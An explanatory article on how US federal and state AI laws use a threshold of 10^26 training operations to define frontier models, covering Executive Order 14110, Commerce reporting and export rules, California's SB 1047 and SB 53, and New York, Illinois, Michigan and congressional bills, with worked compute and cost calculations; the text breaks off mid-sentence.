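# The 10^26 operations threshold in US AI law, from Executive Order 14110 to SB 1047 and after

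## What does 10^26 operations measure, and why was the line drawn there?

Several US laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, to decide which artificial intelligence models are large enough to regulate. The threshold measures the total arithmetic used to train a model. It entered US law on October 30, 2023, in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which made companies report to the government on models above it. That order lasted until January 2025. California now uses the same figure to define a "frontier model". New York and Illinois have also enacted it, in laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

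### Operations, totals and speeds

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers usually write it as FLOP, for floating-point operation. A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. A developer trains the model by having it predict each next piece of a text, measuring the error, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of operations in this process, nearly all of which are multiplications and additions. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

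People easily confuse the total with a speed, because chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second and often shorten that to "FLOPS". The executive order set its reporting threshold for models as a total of 10^26 operations, and its threshold for computing clusters, the groups of linked machines on which developers train models, as a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. The Star's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024), a wire story, mistakenly gave the reporting threshold for models as 10^26 operations "per second". That speed is a million times the cluster threshold, and a machine running at it would reach the model threshold in one second.

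The legal text refers to "integer or floating-point operations". An integer is a whole number, and a floating-point number is roughly the computer's version of scientific notation, an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent. Developers have mostly trained AI models in floating-point arithmetic, but the text probably includes integers because chips can also do fast arithmetic on short, low-precision integers. If only floating-point operations counted, a developer could have kept part of a training run out of the total by doing it in integer arithmetic. This is an inference, because the order defines both kinds of operation but the clause that sets the threshold doesn't explain why it names them.

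Precision makes no difference to the count. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers is one operation, and so is multiplying two 32-bit numbers, although the second takes the chip much more work. *Estimation*, the methods guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models, follows the same rule. The order defines operations loosely, as any mathematical operation "or assignment", and an assignment only stores a value. New York's statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not define the term. The usual estimates count only multiplications and additions. Regulators would presumably accept that, but a developer just under the threshold might want to check with them.

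New York's act requires the developer to count the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the same rule in California's law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has it almost word for word. Computing that the developer later uses to answer users' questions does not count toward the total. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from its main figure, so its published estimates can be somewhat lower than the legal number.

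### From parameters and tokens to chip-hours

For language models there is a standard shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and text that the developer runs through the model twice counts twice. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes for each parameter and token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the machine performs two operations: it multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations, because the machine has to calculate how the error depends on the parameter and on the incoming number.

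Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13), right at the threshold. A model with half the parameters and twice the tokens would take the same number, so the threshold does not correspond to any particular model size. Based on parameter count and dataset size, Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. With 405 billion parameters, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

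Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into groups, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The formula should count only the parameters used for each token, because the others do no arithmetic on it. If the trillion-parameter model above used 100 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same 16.7 trillion tokens would take 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. A regulator who knows only the advertised parameter count can therefore overestimate the operations by a factor of ten.

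The total can also be expressed as machine time. Suppose a chip is rated at 10^15 operations per second. Large training runs typically get 30 to 50% of the rated speed, according to Epoch AI's figures, because chips spend time waiting for memory and the network. At 40%, the chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, to reach 10^26. With 20,000 chips, that would take about 145 days.

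The hours required vary greatly with the hardware. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) calculated them for two generations of Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Rated operations per second | Share of rated speed achieved | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10^15 | 40% | 69 million |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit numbers | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | 35 million |
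| Nvidia A100, 16-bit numbers | 3.1 × 10^14 | 60% | 150 million |

Clark's 60% utilization figure for the A100 is anecdotal and above Epoch AI's usual range; at 40%, the older chip would need about 220 million hours. A developer who uses newer chips or lower-precision number formats finishes sooner, but the count is still 10^26. The calendar time has shrunk quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, compared the largest site of December 2025 with the training of GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field when the executive order appeared. The site could do more than 20 such runs a month, so by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, it could perform 10^26 operations in about a week.

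Outsiders can estimate the training compute of a model whose size the developer keeps secret by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed achieved and the training time. Where even those details are missing, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The legal duties fall on the developer, which has far better information than outsiders do.

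### Why regulators wanted a compute figure

Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and the amount of computation used to train it is only a proxy for that. The case for using this proxy starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, parameters and data. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, cites the main studies, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. It adds that more compute has also come with broader and deeper abilities in general, and argues that it therefore probably comes with a higher chance of dangerous ones.

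The last step is the weakest, and the paper is fairly open about this. Scaling laws predict the average error in guessing the next word, but they are a poor guide to performance on any single task. Models get worse at some tasks with scale, at least for a while, and seem to improve suddenly at others, though researchers disagree about how much of that suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Nobody can tell from 10^26 operations alone that a model will be able to do a particular harmful thing. Compute works better as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, which is how Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends it. The most advanced language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would likely appear in them first. A line between GPT-4 and its expected successor would therefore pick out the models to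 test.

Developers can also check a compute threshold before training begins, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities. They can estimate the total by multiplying the planned number of parameters by the planned number of training tokens, then by six. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that companies already plan this number carefully for technical and financial reasons, though the final total is uncertain until training ends. Legal duties can therefore start before a model is finished. The executive order applied to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" the models it covered, and New York's act defines a frontier developer to include one that has started training and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold.

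The paper considered other definitions. A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but someone would have to predict whether an unbuilt model would have them, and the list might grow until it burdened developers who posed little risk. Or the law could exempt any model expected to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. That standard would adjust as the technology improved, but a new model can be smaller than the old one and still have a better algorithm or better data, and the information needed to compare them may be secret. A compute threshold is simpler and more objective than either. Because compute is expensive, the threshold also applies mostly to companies that can afford to comply. Its known drawback was that better algorithms would let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations, so the paper suggested lowering the threshold by formula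 over time, much as other laws adjust sums of money for inflation.

### The choice of 10^26 in 2023

The best evidence about the number itself is second-hand. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attended a briefing where an administration official said the threshold would not cover current models but would probably cover the next generation of leading ones. *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reports his account. Scharre also called computing power a "crude proxy" for capability. Other reporting fits his account. Scientific American expected the rule to apply to the next version of GPT, and KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reports that people who drafted such rules conceded they were an imperfect way to separate the best existing systems from their successors.

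Epoch AI's estimates fit as well. They put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, and Henshall reported that no model had yet reached it. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, which GPT-4 had already passed by the same estimate. Henshall also cited Epoch AI's finding that the compute behind leading models had been doubling every six months. At that rate, a fivefold gap closes in about 14 months. This predicted the next generation's arrival fairly well, since the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, was released in February 2025, between 15 and 16 months after the order.

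The figure for GPT-4 is uncertain because OpenAI never published it, and Epoch AI estimated it from second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch's methods guide lists GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a grade whose 90% range extends by a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that range reaches well past 10^26. The official's remark is better evidence than this estimate that GPT-4 fell below the threshold.

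The order treated the number as provisional. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and 10^26 applied "until such technical conditions are defined". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also describe the order's figures as temporary in *Beyond FLOPs*, and observe that US and European regulators chose different thresholds without explaining either.

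*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that appeared three months before the order, used 10^26 twice. It could plausibly have influenced the White House's choice, but no documentary link has turned up. The paper hardly argued for the figure. It offered 10^26 once as an example of a threshold and once as a possible cut-off for exempting smaller models, with "(say)" before the number and a footnote on what such a run would cost. It declined to make a firm recommendation on the definition as a whole. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have served the official's stated aim about as well, and 10^26 was probably chosen partly because it is a round number.

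## What did federal rules require of models above the line?

Executive Order 14110 required companies with models above 10^26 operations to report on their work to the government, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. The requirement was limited to reporting partly because section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that US industry can supply the national defense. Section 4.2 used the act's power to collect information, which allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to study industrial capacity.

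### The reporting duties in section 4.2

The Biden administration told the Secretary of Commerce to collect three kinds of information from companies. A company had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and explain what it had done to meet its safety objectives.

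The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The interim wording covered tests that "the company has conducted", so a company that had run none had no results to report.

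The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt it. The definition did not include the 10^26 figure, which was only the provisional default threshold for reporting. Commerce could have replaced it with a higher or lower number, or perhaps with a test that did not use compute.

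As a result, the definition and the threshold could cover different models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might have been good enough at hacking to meet the definition, but its developer would have had nothing to report under the default. The default also covered "any model" above 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to report even one that turned out to be harmless.

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, would reach it in about three days, so a well-funded university group could plausibly have crossed it. The order neither explained the lower figure nor defined "primarily". Biological models probably got a lower threshold because they are smaller and more specialized, and might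 help someone design a pathogen with far less training than a general chatbot needs. The threshold also matched the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model less closely for biological models. One with 5 billion parameters could pass 10^23 operations and still be too small to meet the definition, and the order is unclear on whether its developer would have had to report.

Section 4.2 also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. The default threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 each, in machines that shared a single data center and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster just large enough to report could reach the 10^26 operations threshold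 for models in 11.6 days at full theoretical speed, or about 29 days at 40% of that speed.

Another clause of section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This clause drew on the president's emergency economic powers because its stated concern was foreign hackers. By default, the requirement would cover models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign developer could have stayed outside that default test by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

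### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

Commerce had 90 days to start collecting information. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed replacing this single survey with regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

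The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Every quarter, they would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations or cluster above the hardware threshold that they had under way or planned within the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

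The questions were to cover the order's three subjects and a fourth: any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks of concern to national security. This fourth subject would have let BIS ask about almost anything related to safety. BIS listed it among the things the order required, but section 4.2 does not include it.

BIS also had to explain why a law about defense production should cover AI safety tests. It argued that military suppliers already used AI in aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and would need the new general models to stay competitive. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies could build such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure. Its last argument, the closest to the safety concerns in the order, was that adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons, and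 the defense industry had to prepare for that.

The proposal kept 10^26 for models but changed some of the surrounding terms:

- For clusters, it raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share one data center.
- It specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which matches the usual estimates.
- It left biological models, with their lower threshold, to a separate survey.

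BIS also counted operations by training run, whereas the order had counted them by model. It defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns from data, and included fine-tuning among its examples. If a developer had used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 would have exceeded the threshold, but the developer could have argued that neither run did. BIS would probably have rejected that reading, though the text did not rule it out.

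BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology companies, exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and clusters. It also estimated that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each company if all 15 reported. The range is wide for an agency that had already surveyed the industry, and BIS may have kept it vague to protect confidential answers.

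President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. BIS had not made its rule final, so no quarterly reports came due. BIS stated that it had collected some information from companies through the January 2024 survey. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential, and BIS named neither the companies nor their models, so it is not publicly known whether any company reported a model above 10^26 operations. Grok-3, probably the first model to cross the threshold, appeared a few weeks after the revocation. xAI probably did much of the training while the order was in force, when even planned training was reportable.

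### Export controls on model weights

In January 2025, a week before the administration changed, BIS gave the same number a stronger legal effect in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule mostly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added an entry, 4E091, to the list of goods and technology that need an export license. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a license, or an exception such as those for companies from close allies, before sending these weights abroad.

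4E091 did not apply to open-weight models, whatever their training compute. It also did not apply to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Guarding a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model. The control would therefore have loosened each time a developer published a stronger open-weight model, without officials having to revise the threshold. When counting operations, BIS included the original training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation.

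The model control never had much practical effect. By Epoch AI's estimates, no released model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when the rule appeared, and companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. After that, 4E091 no longer constrained developers in practice, although the announcement did not formally repeal the rule.

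### Benchmarks or compute in 2026

The federal government again took an interest in a test for powerful models after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. Two different approaches appeared within days of each other that June.

President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It selects models by what they can do. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies including the National Security Agency were to develop classified benchmarks of cyber ability and use them to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". The order left the agencies to define that term by August 1. Participation is voluntary. A company that takes part gives the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

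A benchmark measures the ability that worries officials, so it can identify a small model that is good at hacking. But officials can run it only once a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. The benchmarks are also classified, so a company may struggle to predict whether its model will qualify. A hacking test would miss a model that is dangerous only because it can help with biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service adds that coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

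The administration soon went beyond voluntary review. On June 12 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer who works on AI policy, writes that this was in practice an order to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls the legal powers used ad hoc and potentially questionable, and argues that Congress should replace them with a proper statute.

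On June 4, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft, to gather comments before introducing a bill. The draft returns to the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its definition of a frontier model follows the state laws and counts operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with those from the original training run, which would have settled the ambiguity in the 2024 proposal.

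Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that also used 10^26 operations to define an "advanced artificial intelligence system". The bill let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could put one into effect.

The June draft added a revenue test. A company and its affiliates would need more than $50 million in combined annual revenue for the company to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million for it to count as a large one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers. Under the draft, a start-up that had raised billions from investors but had no sales could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and have no obligations as a frontier developer.

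Companies that met both tests would have had to do more than under the 2023 order, and do much of it in public. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the main duties. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, risk assessments and safeguards. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire licensed outside auditors to check it. Fines could reach $1 million a day. In return, the draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models.

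Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House on July 23. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and changed the financial tests.

| Category | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26; revenue above $50 million in the previous calendar year | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 |
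| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
| Very large frontier developer | No such category | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |

A company must meet both financial tests to count as large under the July bill, so a start-up with no sales would not qualify, however much it spent on AI. It would still be a frontier developer, but it would be exempt from the duties that apply only to large ones, including publishing a risk plan and having a yearly outside audit. A very profitable company that had spent only $500 million on AI over three years would also be exempt.

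The July bill would also let a Commerce official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The factors to consider include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it. The 2023 order had let Commerce move the threshold in either direction.

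LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee the day it was introduced. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The compute threshold and financial tests described here come from the July bill.

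## How did SB 1047 and later state laws change the test?

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, took its threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110 but imposed much heavier duties on developers. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. These duties applied only to a "covered model", a definition that legislators rewrote several times in 2024, most importantly by adding a minimum training cost.

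### From similar performance to $100 million

The March 20, 2024, version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). This second test would have covered a developer who reached the same ability with less computing.

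By early June, the bill's alternative test compared a new model with one that could have been trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This fixed the level of ability, so as training methods improved, fewer operations would have been needed to reach it, and the bill would have become stricter each year without an amendment. But a developer would have had to predict the benchmark scores of a model it had not yet trained and compare them with those of a hypothetical one.

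Wiener dropped the alternative in June. In the version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Salaries and data did not count toward the $100 million. The developer would reasonably estimate the computing cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips would have counted the cost of renting them.

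### The effect of the cost test

A model was covered only if it passed both tests, so the harder one to pass determined coverage. The example chip described earlier needs about 69 million chip-hours for 10^26 operations, which cost $100 million at a rental price of about $1.44 an hour. Above that price, every model over 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the cost test exempts none of them. Below it, a developer can exceed 10^26 operations and still be exempt.

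| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations a model must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

In 2024, 10^26 operations already cost close to the bill's $100 million threshold. Clark's rough calculation that year put the cost at about $70 million on Nvidia's H100 chips and $110 million on its older A100s. Given the chip-hours he used, those costs imply rents of about $2.00 and $0.73 an hour. On H100s, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have determined which models were covered from the start. On A100s, a model just over 10^26 operations would have passed both tests. The bill did not specify whether developers should use the price of the chips they had used or a market average, or how to treat discounts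 for long contracts, so a developer somewhat above 10^26 operations could have argued that the bill did not apply.

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have raised the dollar figures each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer prices. With 3% inflation, $100 million would have become $103 million, so the threshold would have risen even if chip rental prices had stayed the same.

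From January 1, 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have replaced 10^26 with another number by regulation, but only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million. Once $100 million bought more than 10^26 operations, the agency could have narrowed the bill's coverage but not widened it. Suppose $100 million bought 3 × 10^26 operations, and the agency lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 because smaller models had become dangerous. The bill would have covered no additional models, because a model still had to cost more than $100 million. Raising the threshold to 5 × 10^26 would have exempted some models. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027, and concluded that the agency could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

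### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Legislators also had to decide who was responsible when one company fine-tuned another's model. An early June draft shifted responsibility to the second company if it used more than 25% of the original training compute. The Assembly committee's version replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, this lowered the threshold from 2.5 × 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original run. A fixed number was also easier to apply, since the second company did not need to know how much compute the first had used.

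In August, legislators added a $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuning, which mattered less than the $100 million test. At a rent of $1.44 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations on the example chip cost about $30 million, so the $10 million minimum would have exempted no one unless the rent fell below $0.48 an hour.

The definition of a "derivative" was clumsily drafted, though. The original developer stayed responsible for derivatives of its model, but the final text counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as one only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excluded cheaper fine-tuning, which is the most common kind. The drafters almost certainly intended the reverse, and thezvi read the bill as keeping the original developer responsible whenever the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million.

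### Did the cost test weaken the bill?

Some of the bill's supporters complained that the June change had severely weakened it. The old definition would have covered less expensive models as training methods improved. Under the new one, cheaper chips and better algorithms would have let developers train ever more capable models that stayed exempt because they cost less than $100 million.

The Assembly committee addressed a different worry, that the bill would burden start-ups and academics. It stressed that the duties applied only to models whose computing cost over $100 million, and that no agency could lower that figure. Others who favored the bill thought the change would do little harm. They expected leading companies to spend far more than $100 million on each new model, so any new danger would probably appear first in a model the bill still covered.

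That defense works for the first few years. It's much weaker once a dangerous ability is known and other developers can reproduce it for $50 million, because the bill would have needed an amendment to cover them. The cost test was probably a reasonable compromise because it made clear that small developers were exempt, but a threshold that started at $100 million and fell over time would have protected them in 2024 without the same long-term problem.

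### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected to using a model's size and cost to decide whether to regulate it. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the public might wrongly feel protected. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* quotes his criticism that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

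The point about small models applies as much to a compute threshold as to a cost test. For the harms SB 1047 addressed, the point about settings is less convincing, because someone may plan a biological attack using a general chatbot from an ordinary account. A law that covered only AI used in hospitals, banks or power stations would miss that.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework, and the group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledged the objection about size, stating that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September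 2025*, 2025).

### SB 53 and the revenue test

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sets no minimum cost, so as chips get cheaper, more developers will be able to afford 10^26 operations and will come under the law. SB 1047 did set a minimum cost, so a model would have needed more operations to be covered as chips got cheaper.

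The law has no separate threshold for fine-tuning another company's model. Its definition of a frontier developer, which the California Department of Technology sets out in full, covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the 10^26 test. A company that fine-tunes a published frontier model with 9 × 10^25 operations is therefore not a frontier developer. SB 1047 would have made that company responsible for the resulting model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

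SB 53 divides developers into two groups by revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the test by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that legislators raised the figure from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill to address opponents' objections.

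Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model that covers details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a full plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

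Revenue is a better guide than training cost to whether a company can afford this work, but it has little to do with how dangerous the company's models are. A start-up with no sales has only the lighter duties, however large its models. Under SB 1047, it would have had the full set of duties as soon as the computing to train a model cost more than $100 million. A company that passes $500 million in revenue for the first time during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, even if its models have not changed.

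### New York, Illinois and Michigan

New York's legislature started out closer to SB 1047. As passed, the RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model also counted as a frontier model if it was distilled from a stronger frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

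This looks like a way to catch cheap copies, but it would have caught few of them. The duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A rival that spent $20 million distilling another company's frontier model would have made a frontier model and owed nothing. The clause mainly affected companies that already qualified through a bigger model and were distilling smaller versions of it. (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original developer test as including $5 million on a single frontier model, but the version that passed used $5 million only for distilled models.)

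Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that replaced the whole text of New York's law. The New York State Senate's amended version uses California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test, and drops the distillation clause, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers.

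The amendments also cut the maximum fines, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. These fines apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish required documents, report incidents or follow their own plans. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York, but the clause on fines does not mention these developers. The revenue test therefore affects enforcement as well as which duties a developer has.

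Illinois adopted the same two numbers in SB 315. Dougherty (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and that lawmakers estimate Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the US AI market. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California and New York law have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. SB 1047 had also required audits, but legislators removed them from SB 53.

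Michigan's HB 4668 would drop the count of operations. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines a large developer as one that has used computing worth at least $5 million at market prices on one foundation model, and at least $100 million on all its foundation models of the past 12 months. At $1.44 an hour, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations on the example chip, a twentieth of the threshold elsewhere. A company that trained 20 such models in a year would qualify, but a company that trained only one model, with 10^26 operations for $70 million, would not. The yearly total measures how much AI development a company does, and would be harder to avoid by splitting work among several models. But as prices fell, $100 million would still buy more operations. According to LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025), the bill was still in a House committee in March 2026.

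| Law or bill | Which models | Which developers have the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; fine-tuned versions from 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Any developer of a covered model |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; distilled versions over $5 million | Over $100 million in total computing for frontier models |
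| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act, as amended; Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations, including later training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Michigan HB 4668 (in committee in March 2026) | Foundation models, with no compute threshold | At least $5 million of computing for one model and $100 million for all models in 12 months |

### Who can change the number

No state agency can now change the threshold in California. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and send recommendations to the Legislature. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider:

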